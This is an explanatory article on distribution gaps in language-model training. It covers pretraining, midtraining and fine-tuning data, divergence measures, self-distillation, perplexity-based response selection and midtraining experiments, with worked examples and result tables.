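# Distribution gaps in the post-training of language models, and adding data to close them

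## How language models are trained, and what their data look like at each stage

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train one in stages. The first stage uses trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Later stages use much smaller collections, mostly questions and instructions paired with the responses the developer wants. These collections differ from the first-stage text in format, topic and the range of situations they contain. Researchers call such a difference a distribution gap. To narrow this gap, several methods add data to the later stages. The added data can be ordinary web text, rewritten documents, or text that another model writes to supply what a collection lacks.

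### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the training loss is

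$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.61. An optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text. The text needs no labels, because it already contains the correct answer at every position. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, can therefore use almost any text a developer collects.

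### The stages and their data

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one. Pretraining uses a massive and diverse corpus. Post-training, which covers everything from the first fine-tuning onwards, often uses a dataset that is orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower in topic. Many developers now add a midtraining phase between the two, which continues next-token prediction on more specialised text, such as code, mathematics and written instructions, while keeping some general text in the mixture. Midtraining has no standard definition, so the paper supplies a working one for its experiments.

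Few developers publish enough detail to quantify the data at each stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does so for Olmo 3, a family of models it announced on 20 November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data sources row by row. The table in this section covers the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table's midtraining and fine-tuning percentages are sums over the published rows.

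| Stage | A typical example | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, a scientific paper, a file of code | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents | Web pages 76%, scientific PDFs 14%, code 7%, mathematical web pages 3%, other papers and encyclopedias 1% |
| Midtraining | A high-quality web page, a rewritten maths page, a question with its answer | 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents | Web pages 27%, code 20%, mathematics 19%, questions and answers 14%, reasoning traces 8%, instructions 6%, scientific PDFs 5% |
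| Long-context extension | A scientific paper of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | 50 billion tokens | Long documents 34%, midtraining data 66% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer | 2.27 million examples | Mathematics and science 42%, code 30%, chat and instruction following 20%, other languages 4%, safety 4% |

To build the pretraining corpus, the team started from 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. They sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, raised the share of science and software, and allowed up to seven copies of the best pages. They saved question-and-answer pairs and chat transcripts for later, partly because there is too little of this data to fill a corpus this size and partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores. Midtraining adds these formats, but without the special markers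 that later separate a user's turn from the assistant's. The long-context extension then continues midtraining with longer documents, raising the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the desired responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers usually compute the loss only on the response, so it learns to answer prompts rather than to write them. A typical Olmo 3 example is a maths problem followed by a long chain of reasoning and a solution. Other examples include coding tasks, requests with conditions that a program can check, and harmful requests that the model should refuse.

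The 2.27 million fine-tuning examples include many repeated prompts. About 753,000 of them come from one collection of maths problems in which each problem appears 16 times with different solutions, so they cover only about 47,000 distinct problems. Some material is also more common in the fine-tuning set than in the much larger pretraining corpus. Ettinger and her colleagues kept only English pages from the web crawl, but the fine-tuning set has 98,597 examples from Aya, a multilingual collection.

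Preference training is the next stage for Olmo 3. Each example is a prompt with two responses, one better than the other. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the model's probabilities before this stage. The model learns from the difference between the two responses. When the team fine-tuned the model further on responses from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from another developer, its performance fell. When they paired the same kind of response with a deliberately poorer one and trained on the difference, its performance improved.

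In reinforcement learning, the dataset contains prompts and a way to score responses, but no responses for the model to copy. Developers choose the prompts, and the model learns from responses it writes itself. A checker scores each response (for a maths problem, by comparing the final answer with the known one), and training then makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The Olmo 3 team extended this stage from mathematics to code, instruction following and general chat.

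The order of the training stages and their relative sizes vary between models. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and midtrained on about 1.9 trillion. Its developers then trained five experts by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and only then applied supervised fine-tuning, on 330 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset is about one forty-sixth the size of the pretraining dataset, so the data still shrink from pretraining to midtraining to fine-tuning, but by much less than the phrase "orders of magnitude" suggests.

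### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model, called the generator. It can be produced in quite different ways. For one Olmo 3 midtraining source, the team had a Qwen3 model rewrite mathematical web pages. For another, they had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. For a third, they generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 in the training portion of a maths benchmark.

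The team labels a little over 57% of the midtraining tokens as synthetic. Most of the reasoning traces in the fine-tuning set come from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Some projects also use synthetic text in pretraining, and the K2 Team produced about 10 trillion tokens of it. The word "synthetic" refers only to a text's origin, so a synthetic text can be an encyclopedia article or a conversation.

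### A dataset as a sample from a distribution

Statisticians treat a dataset as a finite sample from a probability distribution, with each example drawn independently in the simplest case. For text data, the distribution assigns a probability to every possible text. For fine-tuning data, it consists of the probability of each prompt and the probability of each response given that prompt.

This is an idealisation, because people set the proportions of the Olmo 3 corpus rather than drawing pages from a source that already had them. The distribution is best understood as representing the whole recipe of collection, filtering and mixing. Someone who applied the same recipe to a new crawl of the web would get different pages, drawn from roughly the same distribution.

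An input is out of distribution when the training distribution gives it zero or negligible probability, though there is no agreed threshold for "negligible". An input can be missing from the training set and still be in distribution. A new algebra problem of a familiar type is one example, because the process that produced the training set could easily have produced it too. Whether a request for tax advice in Welsh counts as out of distribution depends on what one compares, because the topic may be common in the data, the language rare, and the combination missing altogether.

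Rare material can also be missing by chance. If a kind of prompt has a probability of one in a million, a set of 2.27 million independent draws has about a one in ten chance of containing no examples of it. Repeated prompts, as in the Olmo 3 maths data, reduce the number of independent draws and so increase that chance.

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, give to the same event. When the possible outcomes can be listed, it equals half the sum of the differences:

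$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

If 90% of texts are documents and 10% are conversations under $P$, and the split is even under $Q$, the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is $\frac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4$. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two distributions a text comes from, someone who sees the text can guess its source correctly with probability at most $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$, which is 70% here.

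The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over draws from $P$, the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For the same two distributions, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \approx 0.51$. Because the order of the arguments matters, KL divergence is not strictly a distance. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation never exceeds $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Using $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, this bound is about 0.43, just above the actual total variation of 0.4.

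If texts come from $P$ and a model assigns them probabilities $Q$, the expected value of $-\log Q(x)$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ plus the entropy of $P$, which does not depend on the model. Lowering the next-token loss therefore lowers the KL divergence from the data to the model.

When $Q$ gives zero probability to something that $P$ contains, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite, but total variation can still be small. Suppose $P$ is still 90% documents and 10% conversations, and $Q$ contains only documents. Total variation is 0.1, but the KL divergence is infinite because it includes the term $0.1\ln(0.1/0)$. If $Q$ instead gives conversations a small probability $q$, the divergence is about 0.37 at $q = 0.001$ and 1.06 at $q = 10^{-6}$, and it grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, by about 0.23 for each further factor of ten. The reverse divergence is finite, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) =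 \ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$, because a draw from $Q$ never produces a conversation.

Total variation and KL divergence are useless for comparing real datasets document by document. Two corpora rarely share a whole document, and once any overlap is removed, the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, whatever the corpora are about. Researchers therefore have to compare something coarser. Liu and colleagues compare how often individual tokens occur, which takes little compute but captures little of the text's meaning. Another option is to compare what happens inside a model when it processes the text.

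### Features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In the 7B K2-Horizon model, the list has 4,096 entries. A single entry seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for features, which are recurring patterns that span many entries. Features often match a concept, such as French text or a polite refusal.

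A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such patterns. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, set out a common form of it. An encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers into a vector $z$ of $k$ feature activations, where $k$ is much larger than $d$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}W), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = zW^{\top}$$

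$W$ is a table of $d \times k$ learned numbers with one column per feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Encoder and decoder share the same table in this version; others learn two. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss. Together they favour accurate reconstructions of $\mathbf{x}$ that use few features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

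A toy case shows how $k$ can exceed $d$. Let activations have two entries and let the columns of $W$ be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The activation $(2, 0)$ gives $\mathbf{x}W = (2, 0, -1.2)$, which ReLU turns into $z = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly. The activation $(-1.8, -2.4)$ gives $z = (0, 0, 3)$, and the decoder again returns the original activation exactly. Three features fit into two dimensions because only one is active at a time.

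Li and his co-authors describe a whole text by taking each feature's highest activation over all the tokens. This turns each text into a list of $k$ numbers, and a dataset into a sample from a distribution over such lists. We can then compare datasets using total variation and KL divergence, even when no two texts are the same.

The autoencoder represents each feature as a column of numbers, without a name. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages around the points where the feature is most active. A person or a language model then writes a short description of what those passages have in common. If the strongest passages are all apologies from customer-service staff, the description might be "formal apology". The method has known weaknesses. The strongest passages may not resemble those where the feature is weakly active, some features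 have no evident theme, and a second autoencoder with a different $k$ or $\lambda$ will divide the same activations differently. Each description is therefore a guess, which researchers can test by checking whether a reader who has only the description can predict which new passages will activate the feature.

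## Three different gaps that share one name

Measures such as total variation and KL divergence compare two distributions, but researchers who write about a "distribution gap" do not all compare the same two. Liu and colleagues compare pretraining text with post-training data. Li and colleagues compare post-training data with the tasks the finished model should do well. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compare the responses in a fine-tuning set with the responses the model would write itself. A method that narrows one of these gaps can leave another unchanged or widen it.

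| Gap | The two things compared | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Between training stages | Pretraining text and post-training data | Token frequencies in the two corpora |
| To the target | Post-training data and the target distribution | Share of the target's features that appear in the data |
| To the model's own outputs | Responses in the training set and responses the model would write | Perplexity of the training responses |

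A fine-tuning set pairs prompts $x$ with responses $y$. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of a prompt in the set, and $r(y \mid x)$ the probability of a response to that prompt. The gap to the target depends mainly on $q$, and the gap to the model's own outputs depends on $r$. The gap between training stages depends on $q$, $r$, and the layout of the text. A developer can change $q$ alone by collecting new prompts, or $r$ alone by writing new responses to the old ones.

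### Pretraining text and post-training data

Post-training data can differ from pretraining text in format, topic or style. In a chat transcript about cooking, only the format is new, since the web covers cooking extensively. A Python file is a continuous document, like most pretraining text, but its content is unlike an ordinary web page's. Style can also differ on its own. A forum thread and an assistant conversation may both consist of questions and answers on the same topic, but forum users write casually and digress, while the assistant's replies are consistently polite and complete.

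No single number measures all of this. The score that Liu and colleagues compute from token frequencies would differ sharply between ordinary prose and the Python file, because brackets and keywords are rare in prose, but it would hardly differ between a recipe page and the cooking chat, which use nearly the same words. The gap also depends on the pretraining corpus. The Olmo 3 corpus includes code, so a Python fine-tuning set is closer to it than to C4, the cleaned web crawl that Liu and colleagues used for pretraining.

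### Post-training data and the target

The target distribution is the range and frequency of inputs on which the fine-tuned model should do well. For a customer-service assistant, it might be next year's messages from customers. Nobody can sample those in advance, so Li and colleagues use a large corpus relevant to the task, called the anchor set, to stand in for them. They define the distribution gap as the total variation distance between the task's distribution and that of the training data. This distance is one term in their bound on the fine-tuned model's error.

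In practice, feature activation coverage (FAC) is the share of task-relevant features active in the anchor set that the fine-tuning set also activates. If 400 such features are active somewhere in the anchor set and the fine-tuning set activates 300 of them, its FAC is 75%. A feature counts as covered however rarely it appears. A set with one example about refunds and 10,000 about passwords covers both, even if customers ask about refunds every day. FAC also depends on the anchor set. If the anchor set contains nothing in Welsh, a fine-tuning set without Welsh can still reach full coverage.

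### Training responses and the model's own responses

The gap to the model's own outputs is the difference between the responses in the training set and those the model would give to the same prompts before fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure it with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For a response of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

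A response has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token in it a probability of 0.5. The minimum is 1, for a response the model predicts with certainty.

Researchers study this gap largely because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. *MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as the rise in loss on text generated by the original model. This rise equals the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over prompts. *MixSD* hypothesizes that improbable tokens in the training responses cause forgetting.

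The loss function gives some support to this idea. When the model assigns the correct next token a probability $p$, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.05 when $p = 0.95$ and 0.99 when $p = 0.01$. Less likely tokens therefore tend to cause larger changes to parameters that the model also uses for other text. Experiments are needed to show whether those changes do harm.

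### How the gaps come apart in one dataset

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems with worked answers. In one problem, Lisa, Jack and Tommy earn 60 dollars washing cars. Lisa earns half the total, and Tommy earns half as much as she does. The question is how much more Lisa earns than Tommy. The reference answer consists of three one-line calculations and a final line with the number 15.

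GSM8K is unusual in both format and topic compared with ordinary web pages. Its distance from the target distribution depends on what the developer wants. The gap is small if the target is more grade-school word problems, but wide if the target is all of school mathematics, because GSM8K has no geometry.

The gap between training data and a model's own outputs depends on the model. Meta's 2023 conversational model, Llama 2 Chat 7B, rewrote the answer about Lisa as a short paragraph that opens with "Here is the response:". A model with no chat training would rarely begin that way, so the rewrite could be less familiar to it than the original.

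The table shows what several changes would do to each gap.

| Change | Between training stages | To the target | To the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the target to geometry | Same | Wider | Same |
| Then add geometry problems with textbook answers | Roughly the same | Narrower | Roughly the same |
| Have the model rewrite every answer | Roughly the same | Same | Narrower |
| Pretrain on more mathematical pages | Narrower | Same | Probably narrower |

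### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues narrow the gap to the model's own outputs by changing the training responses. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt together with the reference answer, and an instruction to write its own response with that answer as a guide.
2. A simple check compares the rewrite with the reference. For a maths problem, it extracts the final number from each. If the numbers differ, the reference answer stays in the training set and the rewrite does not.
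3. The same model trains on the resulting set in the ordinary way, without the reference answer in the prompt.

In symbols, the rewrite is a sample $\tilde{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)$, and the training loss is $-\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$.

Most of the 2024 experiments used Llama 2 Chat 7B and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one dataset at a time, once with the reference answers and once with the rewrites, and then tested it on that dataset's task and on others. The OpenFunctions dataset contains function calls, and MagiCoder contains programming tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

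| Fine-tuned on | Responses | Function calls | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Safe under attack | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | Reference | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| OpenFunctions | Reference | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
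| MagiCoder | Reference | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| MagiCoder | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

"Safe under attack" is the share of responses that are safe when harmful requests include extra text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. "Preferred answers" is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. Training on GSM8K with its reference answers raised the maths score by 2.5 points but cut the share of preferred answers from 66.0% to 23.4%. Training with rewritten answers raised the maths score by 5 points and left the share of preferred answers roughly unchanged.

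Some of these figures are weaker evidence than the rest. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the fall from 13.4% to 9.8% after training on function calls is a loss of six problems. The safety score is based on matching a list of refusal phrases, so a model trained on its own phrasing may score well simply because it still uses those phrases.

Length may also explain part of the difference in preferred answers, since GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour longer ones. In Alpaca, another of the datasets, the reference answer to a request for three types of machine-learning algorithm is one sentence, while the rewrite has a paragraph on each type. Training on either kind of response barely changed scores on general-knowledge tests, which suggests that the reference answers mostly damaged how the model responds and left its knowledge intact.

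To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues mixed rewritten and original responses in varying proportions. As the rewritten share grew, the fine-tuned model's outputs stayed closer to the original model's in wording and meaning, its parameters moved less, and its scores improved. These results fit the explanation, but a larger share of rewrites can also make answers longer and more explicit, and the experiment does not separate that effect from familiarity.

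The method also helped Llama 3 8B, a newer model, though by less. Training on function calls lowered its GSM8K score from 81.6% to 77.8% with reference answers, but only to 79.5% with rewrites.

### Later forms of self-distillation

Comparing final numbers works for arithmetic but not for essays or medical explanations. *RAFT* (2026) keeps the rewriting step and adds a check that works for any topic. It scores how similar the rewrite and the reference are in meaning, and uses the reference instead if the score is below a threshold.

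Other researchers keep the training responses and limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also calls its method self-distillation, but uses the term for a penalty on shifts in the model's output distribution during fine-tuning. In an experiment on teaching new facts, this penalty protected old knowledge better than restricting changes to the parameters. The penalised model kept an accuracy of 0.91 on facts outside the training set. The methods that restrict parameter changes made similar progress on the new facts but ended between 0.78 and 0.84, close to ordinary fine-tuning.

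Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, locate the problem in the way supervised fine-tuning treats each token. The loss rewards only the token in the reference answer. Where the reference has "weight", the word "mass" counts as just as wrong as any unrelated word. Their alternative, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), runs two copies of the model along the reference answer. The teacher has the complete reference answer in its prompt, and the student has only the question. At every position the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens:

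$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y$ is the reference answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. After each step, the teacher's parameters move 1% of the way towards the student's. GCD generates no text, so it avoids the work of rewriting and the risk of a faulty rewrite.

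Zhu and colleagues examined about 200 tool-use prompts at positions where even the teacher was unsure of the reference token. The original model gave that token an average probability of 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.94, and GCD raised it to 0.86. The original model's five most probable tokens kept 10% of the probability after GCD and 5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

GCD improved scores modestly. Across four models with at most 8 billion parameters, its average on four new tasks was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. After training on tool use, its average on five general benchmarks was at most 0.8 points higher. Qwen2.5 3B's average on those benchmarks fell from 64.4% to 59.7% with either method. The comparison leaves out Yang and colleagues' rewriting, so it does not show whether GCD or rewriting works better.

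### Choosing responses by perplexity

Developers often have several acceptable responses to a prompt and can pick the one that suits the model best. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), an early paper on this choice, found that answers written by language models had much lower perplexity for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B than human answers to the same questions. Both models also performed better after training on answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 than on the human answers. The paper's explanation was that a model learns better from familiar text.

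*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) turns this into a selection rule. For each instruction, the developer collects several responses and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Training on improbable responses to the same instructions made performance worse. Some earlier methods instead favour high perplexity, which they use to find difficult instructions. The two practices are compatible because choosing instructions changes what the data cover, and so affects the gap to the target, while choosing responses affects the gap to the model's own outputs.

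The response with lower perplexity can still be the worse one to train on. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained three open models on answers produced in several ways. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, direct answers from Claude had a lower perplexity than step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09). Yet Mistral solved 62.7% of the test problems after training on the step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on the direct ones. Highly redundant answers also had low perplexity on two commonsense benchmarks, although the model would rarely write that way itself. Their low perplexity may be partly due to repetition, which makes the next token easy to predict.

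To fix this, Ren and colleagues put one of the model's own answers to a different question into the prompt as an example of style, then measure the candidate answer's perplexity. This self-aligned perplexity ranked the GSM8K answers correctly, with 2.26 for the step-by-step answers and 2.45 for Claude's. They need only 50 examples of each kind of answer to choose between them. Averaged over all tasks, training on the selected answers gave an accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for the best single kind and 63.0% for the average kind. The choice matters far more on some tasks. For example, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 46% on a tool-use benchmark after training on one kind of answer and 34% after training on another.

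A model learns nothing from a response it can already predict perfectly, so *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) looks for responses that are informative but still close to what the model would produce. For each token, it measures the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) and the rank among the model's candidates for that position. A response's score is its average rank divided by its average surprisal, and lower scores are better.

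A token with a probability of 0.001 has a rank-to-surprisal ratio of 0.43 if it ranks third and 58 if it ranks 400th. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, because its surprisal is close to zero. The ideal token has a low probability but still ranks near the top of the model's predictions.

### When closing one gap widens another

Yang and colleagues print several rewritten answers, one of which contains an error that is not in the reference answer. The prompt is a question about how slicing, or taking part of a list, works in Python. The reference answer correctly explains that a slice ends before its stop position. The rewrite adds the example `a[1:3:2]` and incorrectly describes it as returning the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5. It returns only the element at position 1. Training on this rewrite teaches the model its own mistake. A check on final answers cannot catch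 the mistake, because an explanation has no final answer to extract.

Rewriting can also carry over errors from the reference. In another printed example, the reference answer wrongly lists Tennessee as a city, and so does the rewrite.

A model's usual style can conflict with the format a task requires. One OpenFunctions prompt asks for a function call as a single string. The reference answer contains only that string, but the rewrite adds a heading and a paragraph of explanation. The explanation is typical of a chat model, so the rewrite is closer to the model's own outputs, but a program that expects only a function call might reject it. Rewritten data still gave the better result on OpenFunctions.

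The model writes its "own" version with the reference answer in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it has to work without that answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied the effect on mathematical reasoning. A teacher with rich information in its prompt expresses less doubt as it reasons, and the student learns to do the same. The student improves quickly on a narrow range of training problems but then does worse on unfamiliar ones, where it helps to express uncertainty and change course. Performance fell by up to 40% in experiments on four models, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct. In this case, narrowing the gap to the model's own outputs hurts performance on the part of the target that the training problems do not cover.

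New facts create the sharpest conflict. Zhu and colleagues trained three models on questions about news from September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Before fine-tuning, none of the three answered more than 1.5% correctly. One of the methods they compared was published earlier in 2026 by Shenfeld and colleagues, who also called it self-distillation fine-tuning. In this version, the student trains only on text it has written itself. It writes a response at every training step, and a teacher with the reference answer in its prompt supplies the target probabilities along that response.

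| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on recent news | News questions correct | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 60.5% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues' method | 5.8% | 65.1% |
| GCD | 45.8% | 61.9% |

Shenfeld and colleagues' method preserved general ability best, mainly because the models learned so little from it. All three models trained with it stayed below 11% accuracy on the news questions. A model that has never encountered an event mostly writes wrong answers about it, so the teacher has to give guidance on text that is already wrong. The training text matches the model's own outputs but seldom contains the facts that the target requires.

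A penalty for moving away from the original model runs into the same conflict. Zhu and colleagues added one to ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 3B on the news questions. A penalty weight of 0.1 made little difference to accuracy, but at 0.3 and above the model learned substantially less of the news than with no penalty.

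## Bridging the stages with intermediate data and replay

Self-distillation changes the responses in a fine-tuning set, and penalties limit how far fine-tuning can move the model. Developers can also keep the fine-tuning set as it is and add other data before or during fine-tuning. Midtraining trains the model on specialised text, such as code or mathematics, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Replay mixes ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning stage. Both methods address the gap between training stages, mostly with existing data.

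### A bound on forgetting

Liu and colleagues begin with a short mathematical argument for why midtraining could reduce forgetting. Let $J_P(\theta)$ be the model's loss on pretraining text and $J_T(\theta)$ its loss on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and takes $K$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J_T(\theta_k)$$

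Forgetting is the rise in pretraining loss, $\Delta_P = J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0)$. The argument assumes that both losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change at a limited rate as the parameters move. The constants $L_P$ and $L_T$ are these limits. Let $a_k$ be the dot product of the two losses' gradients at step $k$, which is negative when lowering one loss tends to raise the other. Smoothness caps the damage that one fine-tuning step can do to the pretraining loss:

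$$J_P(\theta_{k+1}) - J_P(\theta_k) \le -\eta\, a_k + \frac{L_P \eta^2}{2}\|\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\|^2$$

Adding up the $K$ steps gives the total forgetting on the left. The squared gradients on the right cannot add up to much if the model has little left to learn. When $\eta \le 1/L_T$, each step lowers the fine-tuning loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\|^2$, and the total reduction cannot exceed the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, $J_T^\star$. The bound is therefore

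$$\Delta_P \le \underbrace{-\eta\,(a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_{K-1})}_{\text{alignment}} + \underbrace{L_P\, \eta\, \big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^\star\big)}_{\text{effort}}$$

The alignment term is large when the steps that help the new task harm the old one. The effort term is large when the model starts far from its best possible performance on the new task. Midtraining on code lowers the starting loss on a later code dataset, so it shrinks the effort term.

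A one-parameter example shows how the terms behave. Let the pretraining loss be $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and the fine-tuning loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, fine-tuning eventually raises the pretraining loss by 0.5. The bound is 0.524, of which the alignment term contributes 0.474 and the effort term 0.05. If midtraining has already moved $\theta$ to 0.5, fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by only 0.375, and the bound is 0.381. The model therefore forgets less during fine-tuning, but its pretraining loss still ends at 0.5 because midtraining had already raised it by 0.125.

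The experiments avoid this problem by measuring the final loss on held-out pretraining text. The bound is a sketch. It assumes plain gradient descent and puts no limit on the alignment term, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that its assumptions hold throughout the training of a large language model.

### Five midtraining mixtures

Liu and colleagues pretrained Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens. The control models saw only C4. The others switched partway through to a mixture of C4 and one kind of specialised data, but trained on the same total number of tokens. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the mixture's share and starting point.

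| Mixture | Share of specialised data | Starts after | Specialised tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in many languages (Starcoder) | 20% | 13 billion tokens | 23 billion |
| Maths problems with worked solutions | 12% | 42 billion | 10 billion |
| Instructions and responses (FLAN) | 5% | 84 billion | 2 billion |
| General knowledge, questions and dialogue (KnowledgeQA) | 20% | 84 billion | 9 billion |
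| Web pages with stricter quality filtering (DCLM) | 20% | 84 billion | 9 billion |

They then fine-tuned each model separately on four small datasets: 5,000 Python examples, 7,500 GSM8K problems, 1,000 general instructions with answers (LIMA) and about 13,700 science questions (SciQ). The next table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's loss (lower is better) on held-out examples after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

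| Midtraining mixture | Python | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C4 only) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code | **1.888** | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Maths | 2.175 | **0.851** | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| Instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| Knowledge and dialogue | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
| Filtered web pages | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

Only the matched pairs improved much. The fall in loss from 2.174 to 1.888 means the model gave the correct next Python token about 33% more probability, on a geometric average. After maths midtraining, the gain on GSM8K was about 10%. No type of midtraining made a noticeable difference on LIMA.

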